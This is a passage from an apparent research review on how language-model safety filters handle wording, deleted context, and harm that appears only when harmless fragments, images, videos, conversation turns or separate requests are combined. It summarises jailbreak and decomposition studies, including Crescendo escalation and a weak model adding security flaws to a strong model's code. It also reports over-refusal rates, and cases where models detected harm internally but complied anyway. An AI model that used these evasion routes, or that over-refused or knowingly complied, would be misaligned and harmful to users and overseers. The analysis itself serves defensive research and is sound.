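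On average across the twelve types, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that matches only its rate on role-play prompts.) The models that refused the fewest safe prompts also refused fewer unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% of these, and Qwen2-VL refused 90.9%.

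Yuan and colleagues also looked for the words that triggered wrongful refusals. In one method, a form of deletion, they masked one word at a time and measured how much the output changed. This identified the trigger word marked by annotators 71% of the time. SHAP, which estimates a word's effect across many combinations of the other words, identified it 82% of the time. The gap makes sense if a word's effect depends on the words around it, since masking a single word tests it in only one context.

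Reducing the influence of the trigger words made models more helpful but less safe. With one such method, Llama 2 13B complied with 96.4% of the safe prompts, up from 86.8%, and with 44% of the unsafe ones, up from 28.5%. Some of the trigger words were there because the user wanted something harmful.

### When the protective part is a scenario

Yuan and colleagues' multi-turn version has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In one, the user is learning German and wants sentences translated. All 600 prompts are safe within their scenario, and many are unsafe outside it. Each prompt also has a label for how it reads without the scenario, so this is the closest of these studies to a labelled deletion test. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how many labels change when the scenario is removed.

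The test procedure may have removed the protective part. The model received the scenario with the first prompt, but from the second turn on it received only the current prompt and up to four of its own most recent answers. It had to infer the scenario from those answers. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with about 70% of prompts over the first five turns, but with 56% over all twenty. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were just under 40% and 27%.

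Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that drifted from what the scenario called for, and say these drifts accumulated. The missing scenario is another plausible cause. If it contributed, some of the later requests had become harmful in the form the model received, and the benchmark counted correct refusals as excessive caution.

When the models were run without context, full compliance generally fell, and DeepSeek-Coder's refusals rose by more than 40 percentage points in some comparisons. It is unclear whether this run also left out the scenario at the first turn, so it isn't a clean test of deletion.

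### Words that set off refusals

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measures how much single words affect whether a model refuses, using eight models. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

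The synonym experiment shows that behaviour can change when a request's meaning does not, so it is evidence of sensitivity to wording rather than of what deletion does to a request. The insertion experiment is harder to classify. When Zhang and colleagues added the most alarming words to 20 harmless prompts, one model's refusals rose by 37 points, and 98.6% of those refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. An added word can change how a reasonable reader understands a request, so the rise may not be entirely an error.

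The same study also tested actual deletion on 57 harmless prompts where the influential unit was a phrase, such as "what steps", instead of a single word. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the phrase, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, with a clear drop in every model except Llama. They note that the deletion changes the request. But the change is in the direction that monotone harmfulness allows, since the models refused the shorter prompts less often.

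In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training examples so that only the harmless parts remained, and kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. In their example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet becomes one about retrieving them "legally and securely". GPT-4o added those words, so the rewriting was not pure deletion.

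A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. When harmful examples had a fifth of the training weight and ordinary instructions had the rest, it refused 71%. It also refused vaguer versions, which dropped several of the original details, 96% of the time after the first kind of training and 45% after the second.

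The models had learned to associate refusal with harmless phrases that happened to occur in harmful requests. A safety filter trained in a similar way could misclassify fragments for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues did not include fragments of harmful prompts in DistilBERT's training data. Xue and colleagues did train on fragments, using the harmless remainders of harmful requests as examples to answer.

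In the modified Llama 3, 248 such examples worked better than about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. But on one set of harmful requests, the share the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. So better training can reduce how often a model misreads fragments, but the model may also miss more harmful requests.

### One changed word or one added fact

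Two further studies show how much a correct verdict can depend on a small part of the input, though neither deletes anything. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) wrote 57 pairs of questions about photographs. The two questions in each pair differ by one word and have opposite safety labels, which two annotators checked. For example, with a photograph of a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not.

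Three models judged both questions correctly in 43, 39 and 28 of the 57 pairs. Changing "behind" to "beyond" replaces a word rather than deleting one, so these pairs are evidence only about sensitivity to wording. They still support the view that a label belongs to the whole input, because neither word is alarming by itself.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested twelve models on 351 cases, with and without an added fact that reversed which of several actions was safe. For example, waiting may normally be better than shutting down a computer process, but not if that process is encrypting the company's files. When a model chose correctly without the fact, it repeated that choice 32.4% of the time after the fact made the choice harmful. The corresponding rate for everyday commonsense questions was 15.1%.

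Few of these errors came from failing to understand the new fact. When Choi and Kwon asked three models what would happen if they kept the old choice, the models predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had kept it. Doubt about the new fact played a part, since calling it unverified raised the rate of keeping the old choice from 25% to 44.4% in seven models.

The labels here apply to actions, not requests, but each pair can also be read as a deletion, from the longer text to the shorter. Shutting down the process is right when the text mentions the encryption, but may be wrong if someone deletes that sentence. Choi and Kwon also tested three guardrails that checked only the proposed action, and they caught none of the 24 actions that the new facts had made harmful. A control that received the facts caught all 24, so the missing context in that experiment caused misses, not false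 alarms.

### Compression that changes the answer but not the request

The clearest change in behaviour comes from a study in which every word of the request contributes to the model's input. Context compression turns a text into a short series of vectors, so that a model has less to process. Systems usually compress long documents and leave the user's question as it is, but Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the whole request and gave the model only the resulting vectors. They tested two kinds of compressor, ICAE and ARC, each trained to preserve the meaning of a text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused before and after compression.

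| Model and compressor | Nguyen and Lin's own test set | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons. In the two models that used ICAE, Nguyen and Lin also measured the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal. It was strong for ordinary harmful requests but collapsed for the compressed versions. They argue that the compressors learned to preserve meaning but were not rewarded in training for preserving the features that trigger a refusal. Adding a correction to the compressed vectors restored refusals to near their original level, which suggests that the models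 had not lost the ability to refuse.

The true labels did not change, since the user was asking for the same thing. The fall in refusals may overstate the harm, because the automatic judge only sorted answers into refusals and non-refusals, so a confused answer counted as a non-refusal. The models are also small and now old. Still, the results show why a model's reaction is a poor substitute for a true label in a deletion experiment. If a model answers a shortened request, the deletion may have made the request safe, or it may only have weakened the signal that leads to refusal.

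### An experiment to measure the rate

None of these studies has people label what deletion leaves of ordinary and protective requests, so none gives the rate of true flips. The labelling experiment proposed earlier could measure it with three groups of safe requests:

- 1,000 drawn at random from real use, to show how common true flips are
- 210 with a protective part, 30 for each of the seven kinds described earlier, to show which kinds are most fragile
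- 210 of similar length with no protective part, to show how often a filter misreads harmless fragments

People would first confirm that each full request is safe under the chosen policy. Labeling again under a policy that ignores stated purposes would show how much the answer depends on the choice of policy.

For each request, a program would produce every remainder left by deleting up to twenty words from the end or one block of up to three words from anywhere. It would also produce 50 random remainders with up to three scattered words deleted. A 15-word request would yield about 100 remainders, so the full set would have roughly 142,000. At three seconds each, one person could remove the fragments that contain no request in about 120 hours, and a second person would recheck a sample. Three people would then label the rest. The flip rate for scattered deletions would be a lower bound because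 only a sample of them would be tested.

People who label the words left after a deletion must not see the original request, or they will fill in what is missing. They should get these remainders in random order, mixed with complete harmful requests, and be able to answer "unclear". Many labellers would choose that answer for "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for our".

The researchers would then run the safety filter on the same texts, including the full requests, and calculate three quantities for each deletion mode:

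- T, the share of safe requests with at least one remainder that people label harmful
- c, the share of those requests that the deletion filter rejects
- M, the share of safe requests with no harmful remainder that the deletion filter rejects anyway

The false-alarm rate is then cT + M. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 random requests have a harmful remainder, and the deletion filter rejects 18 of those and 5 others. Then T is 2%, c is 0.9 and M is 0.5%, so the false-alarm rate is 2.3%. A perfect filter would have M = 0 and c = 1, so its rate would still be 2%. Better filters bring the rate closer to T, which depends only on the requests, the policy and the permitted deletions.

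To measure behaviour shifts separately, the researchers would give the answering model each full request and a copy with one unimportant word replaced by a synonym, and collect ten answers to each. The difference in how often the model refuses the two versions would show how much its behaviour varies when the request's meaning stays the same.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to be useful. If ten requests had a harmful remainder, the true rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If none did, it would probably be below 0.3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a perfect filter used with deletion would wrongly reject a thousand requests a day on a service that receives a million safe ones.

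## Can harmless pieces add up to harm within one prompt or conversation?

In deletion experiments, researchers remove words from a safe request. To test closure under combination, they instead put safe pieces together and check whether the whole is harmful.

A harmful request can go uncaught because a filter never receives all of it, or because a model receives all of it and fails to detect the harm. Suppose a user writes "Write an insulting letter. Address it to my neighbour." A filter that processes one sentence at a time never has the insult and the neighbour in the same input, so it can't catch the request however accurate it is. A model that processes both sentences has all the information it needs to detect the harm. If it writes the letter anyway, the fault is in the model, and better training might correct it.

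Most published experiments test models that receive the whole input. Unless the pieces were harmless on their own, the results aren't evidence against filters that check each piece separately, so it matters who judged the pieces.

### A harmful request in fragments

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, had a language model split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into two, three or four fragments. Every prompt contained the fragments of one request and ended with the same neutral question. Some prompts contained nothing else, while others also had 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books, with the fragments inserted at random points. For comparison, Fu and colleagues built prompts of the same lengths that contained the original request in one piece. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet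 4.5.

Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. An answer counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fully carried out the harmful request. The table gives the share of answers that scored below 5, averaged over the models tested. An answer with some forbidden content could score 4 and count as safe, so this share isn't a refusal rate.

| Book text in the prompt | Safe answers, request in one piece | Safe answers, request in fragments |
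|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% |

The models differed widely. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 averaged 78% on the fragments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 52% and Gemini 3 Flash only 6%. Gemini 3 Flash also fell to 55% when the request was in one piece, so long prompts explain part of its failure. Across all models and lengths, answers to fragmented requests were safe 33% of the time for cybercrime and 62% for harassment, the category closest to the insulting letter.

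Deleting the book text from the long prompts wouldn't have solved the problem, because the models still carried out 44% of the fragmented requests when there was no book text.

### Whether the models worked out the aim

Fu and colleagues tested three models on harmless aims divided in the same way as the harmful ones, and the models reconstructed these aims 95% to 100% of the time. (Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so each may rest on only about 20 cases.) They did not directly measure how often the models inferred the harmful aims, but the unsafe answers are further evidence that the models did so, because a model can hardly carry out a whole request without combining its fragments.

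The written reasoning of one model, GPT-oss-20b, suggests that it failed mostly because it did not detect the harm. With 16,000 tokens of book text and the lowest reasoning setting, 73% of its answers combined the fragments without identifying the result as harmful, 20% gave a warning but complied, and 7% were safe. At the highest setting, 76% were safe. The prompts were the same at both settings, so they contained enough information to detect the harm even when the model missed it.

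Training against harmful requests also helped, but it led to more refusals of safe questions. One method, SafePATH, raised a small model's rate of safe answers to fragmented requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 1.6% to 41%.

### Whether the fragments were harmless

Fu and colleagues had a separate model check all 300 sets of fragments. It found no fragment that stated a complete request, but in 161 sets it found a sign of harm in at least one fragment. An incomplete fragment can still be harmful, and a person might well have objected to some of the flagged ones. The averages in the table include both kinds of set, but only the 139 sets without such signs test whether harmless fragments can add up to harm.

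The 161 sets with a sign of harm can't account for all the failures, however. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash carried out 282 of the 300 fragmented requests, so at least 121 of those must have come from the other 139 sets. If the checking model was right, a filter that read one fragment at a time would have had nothing to flag in those 121.

Some fragments also contained technical facts that belonged in the answer, so anyone able to write such a prompt would already have known much of what the model returned. If harm depends on what the requester gains, these answers' harm scores are too high.

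### Four versions of an image and a question

Pairs of images and questions make a cleaner test, because nobody has to decide where to split the request. For example, a photograph of wild bears is harmless on its own, and so is a question about how to get closer to "them" for a better picture, since "them" could be ducks. But if the question comes with the photograph, explaining how to get closer could get someone killed.

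Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, used 167 pairs of this kind from SIUO, an existing test set. They also replaced the image, the question or both with harmless substitutes, which gives four versions of each pair:

| | Original question | Substitute question |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | harmful | safe |
| **Substitute image** | safe | safe |

This is the AND pattern, in which harm needs both parts. To see what drives a model's refusals, Lee and colleagues give each version a score R, which compares how likely the model is to begin with a refusal and how likely it is to begin by complying. A positive score means that it leans towards refusing. They then split the score into separate terms:

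- both parts substituted: R₀
- original image only: R₀ + τ
- original question only: R₀ + ρ
- both parts original: R₀ + τ + ρ + ξ

Here τ is the effect of the image, ρ is the effect of the question, and ξ is their interaction, meaning whatever the two do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Adding and subtracting the four scores isolates the interaction:

ξ = R(both original) − R(image only) − R(question only) + R(both substituted)

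The same sum works on true labels, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe:

| Pattern | Sum | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| AND: harm needs both parts | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Only the image matters | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| OR: either part suffices | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| Cancelling: the image is harmful unless the question is there | 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 | −1 |

A positive interaction suggests that the harm comes from combining the pieces. A negative one could mean either of two very different patterns, so researchers also need to report the four labels separately.

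A model's refusals are harder to interpret than true labels. Suppose it refuses whenever R is above zero, and that R₀ = −4, τ = 3, ρ = 3 and ξ = 0. With only one original part, the score is −1 and the model complies. With both, the score is +2 and the model refuses. It therefore refuses only the harmful pair, even though the interaction is zero. The two parts' separate effects are enough to pass the threshold together, so the model need not have related the bears to the question. Lee and colleagues treat the interaction as the main cause of refusal but don't publish the sizes of the three terms, so their design offers a way to test this but doesn't settle it.

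They report how often two small models answered the harmful pairs safely. They then trained both models on 1,420 examples. Half were harmful pairs with a refusal, and the other half were ordinary questions about the same images with a helpful answer.

| Model | Safe answers before training | Safe answers after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
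| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.3% | 69.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.2% | 73.7% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

Both models received the image and the question together, so when they answered unsafely, they either failed to detect the harm or detected it and didn't act on it. Simple classifiers reading the trained Qwen model's internal activations could distinguish harmful pairs from the other three versions almost perfectly, even though about a quarter of the model's answers to harmful pairs were still unsafe. This suggests that a model can detect a harmful combination and still comply. But an original question also fits its own image better than a substitute image, and the classifiers may have partly detected that fit.

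For the 167 test pairs, Lee and colleagues relied on SIUO's premise that each part is safe. They checked their training pairs more closely, using a larger model as the judge. Given 122,218 ordinary photographs, that model wrote 8,211 questions, each meant to be harmful only when combined with its photograph. It then rejected 3,244 because the question sounded harmful by itself and 3,349 because the combination was harmless. Only 710 photographs (0.58%) yielded a usable pair.

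That percentage shows how hard it is to make a harmful pair from a photograph and a question that are each harmless. In a study without these checks, many of the supposedly harmless parts could be harmful alone. The percentage doesn't estimate how often real users send such pairs, since users choose their own photographs and questions.

### Sets of images

Several pictures can also be harmful together without any text. A photograph of my neighbour followed by a picture of a pig insults the neighbour, though neither picture does so alone. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,434 harmful sets of individually safe images, most of which they generated. Three large models labelled the sets. If all three agreed, their label stood; otherwise, two human annotators reviewed the set.

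The test used 287 harmful sets of images and 287 safe ones. Commercial moderation services take one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set into a single picture for those services. They tested GPT-5.4 with the images separate and with them joined.

| System | Input | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | joined | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Tencent's moderation service | joined | 30.0% | 16.7% |
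| GPT-5.4 | joined | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | separate images | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | separate images | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | separate images | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield-8B, trained on this dataset | separate images | 92.0% | 9.8% |

The two services mostly missed the harm even when the images were joined so that they received the whole set at once. The unfamiliar format may have contributed, since GPT-5.4 also did worse on joined images. In normal use the services would do no better, however accurate they were, because they would receive the images one at a time, and each image is safe on its own.

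Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most harmful sets of pictures but flagged almost a third of the safe ones. A system that looks for hidden connections will sometimes find one that isn't there. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also supplied the labels when all three agreed, so their scores may be too high.

### Videos that people judged whole and in parts

The best evidence that the pieces were harmless comes from videos. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied videos whose harm arises from the order of the scenes or from the match between picture and sound. They generated 9,725 videos, including safe ones for comparison, and collected others from social media. Twenty people then judged a sample of 144 videos. One group watched whole videos, and a different group saw only the components, in shuffled order. Both groups answered "Does this video contain any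 harmful content?"

| Source of the harmful videos | Judged harmful when whole | Components judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, harm in the order of scenes | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| Generated, harm in picture and sound together | 98.1% | 4.4% |
| Social media | 93.8% | 6.3% |

In safe videos, people judged 2.5% to 5% of the components harmful, so the components of harmful videos looked about as harmless as those of safe ones. Wang and colleagues had selected videos with this property, so the study shows that such videos exist but not that they are common. A filter that judged each component as people do would miss nearly all the harmful videos in this set.

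Their formal definition is slightly looser than the table suggests. It requires some combination of two or more components to be harmful, but not necessarily the whole video. For example, a final scene that shows the neighbour laughing and holding the pig drawing as a birthday present could make the whole video harmless, even though the earlier scenes are harmful in combination. This could not happen if harmfulness were monotone, because adding a scene could never make a harmful combination safe.

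Models did far worse than people at judging the whole videos. With the safety policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 44% of the videos whose harm came from the order of their scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 38% and GPT-5.4 caught 15%. Each flagged at most 1% of the safe videos. On the corresponding videos from social media, Gemini caught 35% and GPT-5.4 caught 19%. Wang and colleagues counted a harmful video as caught only if the model's explanation was also right, so the models may have flagged others for the wrong reason.

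Models usually receive a sample of still frames from a video, so they might have missed the harm because the relevant scene wasn't in the sample. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of frames. Accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames, but between eight and 64 it changed by at most 1.7 percentage points in any of three models. Missing frames can therefore explain errors with two or four frames, but probably not those that remained with 64. Training on the generated videos raised detection by more than 60 points in the strongest models without increasing false alarms, which is further evidence that the input contained enough information to detect the harm.

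### Escalation and combination in conversations

A conversation can become harmful by escalation or by combination. In escalation, the later turns are more harmful on their own. For example, a user asks for a firm letter to the neighbour, then a rude one, then an insulting one. The last request breaks the example policy by itself, so an accurate filter that reads one turn at a time will catch it.

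Turns that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. For example, a user might ask for an insulting letter and, in the next turn, ask the model to address it to a neighbour. A filter has to read both turns to catch this.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the best-known case of escalation, a jailbreak called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It begins with a general question and moves towards a harmful answer in small steps, yet they describe every message as benign. Both descriptions can be right because the later messages refer to the model's replies. Such a message is too vague to be harmful when read alone, but together with the replies it asks for more than the message before it. Whether a turn-by-turn filter could catch the last step therefore depends on whether it reads the message together with the replies it refers to.

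Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks on seven systems by hand, with up to four attempts at each, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases. In two of the 69, a filter that checked the finished answer flagged it. If the last answer contains all of the harm, such a filter can catch it without reading the earlier turns. The systems are now old, and the researchers themselves judged that each message was benign.

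In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how the earlier turns affect the internal activations of a small model, Llama-3-8B. They trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using these activations, and it was right more than 99% of the time on answers to single requests. They then took the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with them.

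As the model received more turns, the classifier labelled a smaller share of the answer's tokens harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn. The answer's words and what a reader could do with them stayed the same, but the earlier turns changed how the model represented the answer. Part of the drop may be classifier error, because the classifier was trained only on single requests and might have been less reliable on any long conversation.

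When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model a whole conversation as one long prompt, the results were nearly identical to those from separate turns. In this model, the results depended on the content of the earlier text and hardly at all on how it was divided into turns. This makes conversations much like the long prompts that Fu and colleagues tested, where the model also had all the text in its context.

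### Whether turns add more than repeated attempts

An attacker gets several chances to succeed in a conversation but only one with a single prompt. Many comparisons don't separate the effect of these extra chances from that of the conversation itself.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for conversations of five turns and 35% for single prompts, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once with probability

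1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88.

So repeated attempts could account for the whole difference. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, so five single prompts would probably succeed less than 88% of the time. Even so, a fair comparison has to give both methods the same number of attempts.

Other measurements also raise doubts about how much multiple turns matter. *PsychJail* (2026) used conversations of up to five turns against four models, with 543 harmful requests for each. The median successful turn was the first, and the mean ranged from 1.20 to 1.37. But the method rewarded early success, so later turns may still help a patient attacker.

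*M2S* (2025) rewrote harmful conversations as single prompts and found that the prompts succeeded about as often as the original conversations, and more often with many models. Like the Llama result, this suggests that the division into turns isn't why such conversations succeed.

*MultiBreak* (2026) points the other way. On first tries, it found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts, including conversations made of prompts that looked benign individually. Counting only first tries removes the advantage of retries, but the single prompts came from a different generator, so the result may reflect how the prompts were written as well as their format.

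Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn methods under the same limits on turns, retries and sampled strategies. Some methods lost much of their advantage, and the ranking also changed with the model that judged success. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that keep generating new ones. These results show how much reported success depends on the amount of searching, but they don't compare conversations with single prompts, because all five methods used conversations. They also don't mean that the problem has gone away, since a method that Zhang and colleagues assembled from parts of two others beat both of them on 19 of 21 models.

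A better experiment would make equal numbers of attempts with a conversation of several turns, the same content in one message, and the last turn alone. If the conversation succeeded more often than the single message, the division into turns would matter. If both succeeded more often than the last turn alone, the earlier content would matter. People would also have to label each turn by itself, as Wang and colleagues' participants did with the components of videos, because a success rate doesn't show whether the turns became more harmful or were harmful only in combination.

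### What a filter loses when it cuts the history

The studies of fragments, images and videos count against filters that judge pieces separately, but they are compatible with monotone harmfulness.

In two of the results, added text changed the model's reaction without making the content less harmful. Models were more likely to carry out fragmented requests when book text surrounded them, and a harmful answer looked less harmful in Llama's internal representation when more of the conversation came before it. Both results are therefore errors by the model, not exceptions in which a safe text has harmful parts.

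Conversations can contain real exceptions, because an earlier turn can make a later request safe. The table shows what happens when a perfectly accurate filter reads only the latest turn.

| Earlier turn | Latest turn | Latest turn alone | Whole conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a firm letter to my neighbour. | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour. | harmful | harmful | correct |
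| Write an insulting letter. | Address it to my neighbour. | safe | harmful | miss |
| All the letters I ask for are props for our comedy sketch. | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour. | harmful | safe | false alarm |
| Write a letter to my neighbour. | Make it polite. | safe | safe | correct |

Cutting the history can therefore cause both kinds of error. In the conversation about the sketch, the protective part is a whole turn, and deleting that turn leaves a harmful request. The same may have happened in XSB's multi-turn test.

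A cautious filter might flag a conversation if either the latest turn or the whole conversation looks harmful. That would catch the letter addressed in a second turn but still reject the letter for the sketch. A filter that classified only the whole conversation could label all four correctly if it were as accurate on long inputs as on short ones. The results for fragments in long prompts suggest that current models are less accurate on long inputs.

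## Can harmless requests sent separately add up to harm?

A filter can read the earlier turns of a conversation if its designer allows it to, but there are no earlier turns when someone sends each request in a new conversation or to another company's model.

In decomposition, a requester splits a harmful task into harmless requests and sends them separately. A model often answers each one, and the requester combines the answers where no filter can check them.

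Suppose a family shares an assistant that handles its calendar and bookings and must keep Maya's surprise party secret from her. In separate conversations, Maya asks which evening her brother has blocked out, which restaurant he phoned on Monday, and which of her friends he has been writing to. Each answer has plenty of ordinary explanations, but together they point to a party.

Suppose Maya initially thinks there is a 1% chance of a party, and that each answer is independently ten times as likely if there is a party as if there isn't. Her estimate rises to about 9% after one answer, 50% after two and 91% after three. By the leakage measure described earlier, each answer alone leaks 0.2, and all three together leak 4.1.

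### A weak model that uses a strong model's answers

In 2024 the strongest models refused most harmful requests, while weaker models that anyone could download often attempted them and failed. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether someone could combine the strong model's skill with the weak model's compliance.

One set of 300 tasks called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote secure, working code, and the weak model then added the flaw.

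The gain could have come from dividing the task rather than using two models. To check, Jones and colleagues also had each weak model do both parts itself. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with Claude 3 Opus as the strong model.

| Weak model | Alone, in one request | Alone, task divided | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
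| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus completed none of the tasks alone, whether or not they were divided. Dividing the tasks without using a second model barely helped Llama 2 70B and made the Mistral and Mixtral models worse, so the large gains came from the strong model's code. With the strong model's help, Mixtral scored six points above its best result alone, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

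GPT-4 judged the code, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The researchers judged the explicit images in another test, without knowing which method had produced each one. When those images were meant to show people in unrealistic settings, neither image model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, but the two together succeeded 30% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested tasks that are hard to divide by hand. For these, the weak model itself generated harmless questions for the strong model to answer. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone, 8.5% when it answered its own questions, and 21.5% when Claude 3 Opus answered them.

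In all these tests, the last request to the weak model was itself harmful, so the full set of requests was not harmless. A filter covering both models could have caught that request, but a company can't impose a filter on a model that runs on someone else's computer. The requests to the strong model were meant to be harmless, and its answers supplied much of the skill.

### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

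A test of decomposition needs tasks that a weak model can't do alone and a strong model won't do when asked directly. Otherwise the requester could use one of the models without dividing the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions to meet both conditions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*.

They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept only questions that three capable models answered the same way, that a safety-trained Claude model refused, and that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

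The next table gives the share of the biology questions answered correctly. Each method could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model that does little better than guessing on these questions, combined the answers to the pieces.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
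| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

With 50 questions, each is worth two points, so the small gaps mean little. The large gap is for GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks much better than it resisted divided questions. This fits the idea that training a model to refuse disguised harmful requests is less effective against requests that aren't harmful by themselves.

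Brown and colleagues found that dividing questions lowered accuracy on those the strong model did not refuse. The gain on refused questions therefore came from obtaining the strong model's knowledge, not from giving the models more steps to work through.

### A defence that keeps the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a filter could tell pieces of the refused questions from pieces of questions that models normally answer. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

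Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

These figures may understate the filters' accuracy because each piece had the same label as the question it came from. When a piece of a harmful question is harmless by itself, the test counts a filter as wrong for correctly calling it safe. If every piece were harmless, a perfectly accurate filter would score about 0.5. Kumar and colleagues' training data for DistilBERT had the same weakness.

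It makes more sense to label the user, because the harm belongs to the whole set of requests. Brown and colleagues' defence is a stateful filter that works in three steps:

1. Score each of a user's requests for harmfulness.
2. Keep the highest-scoring ones, up to 30, however long ago the user sent them.
3. Give these to a model together, and block the user if the model finds a pattern of misuse.

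In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each, this raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because a larger model is better at identifying what several requests have in common. False alarms rose considerably when harmful requests were a small share of a user's traffic.

The method also works only if the pieces look at least slightly suspicious. Maya's three questions would score no higher than the family's other messages about restaurants and calendars, so in a long history they might never be among the 30. The provider must also be able to link the requests to one user.

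### Office tasks, whole and divided

More recent evidence comes from agents, models that use tools to act on files, databases and messages. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced DeCompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, such as tampering with invoices or audit records. They designed the tasks to be divisible, because tasks from older test sets often leave an obviously harmful piece when divided.

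GPT-4o divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, six per task on average. The agents received these one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each. Only an agent's changes to the company's files and records carried over.

In the table, an agent counts as having refused a divided task if it refused at least one piece, and as having completed a task only if the final result passed every check.

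| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
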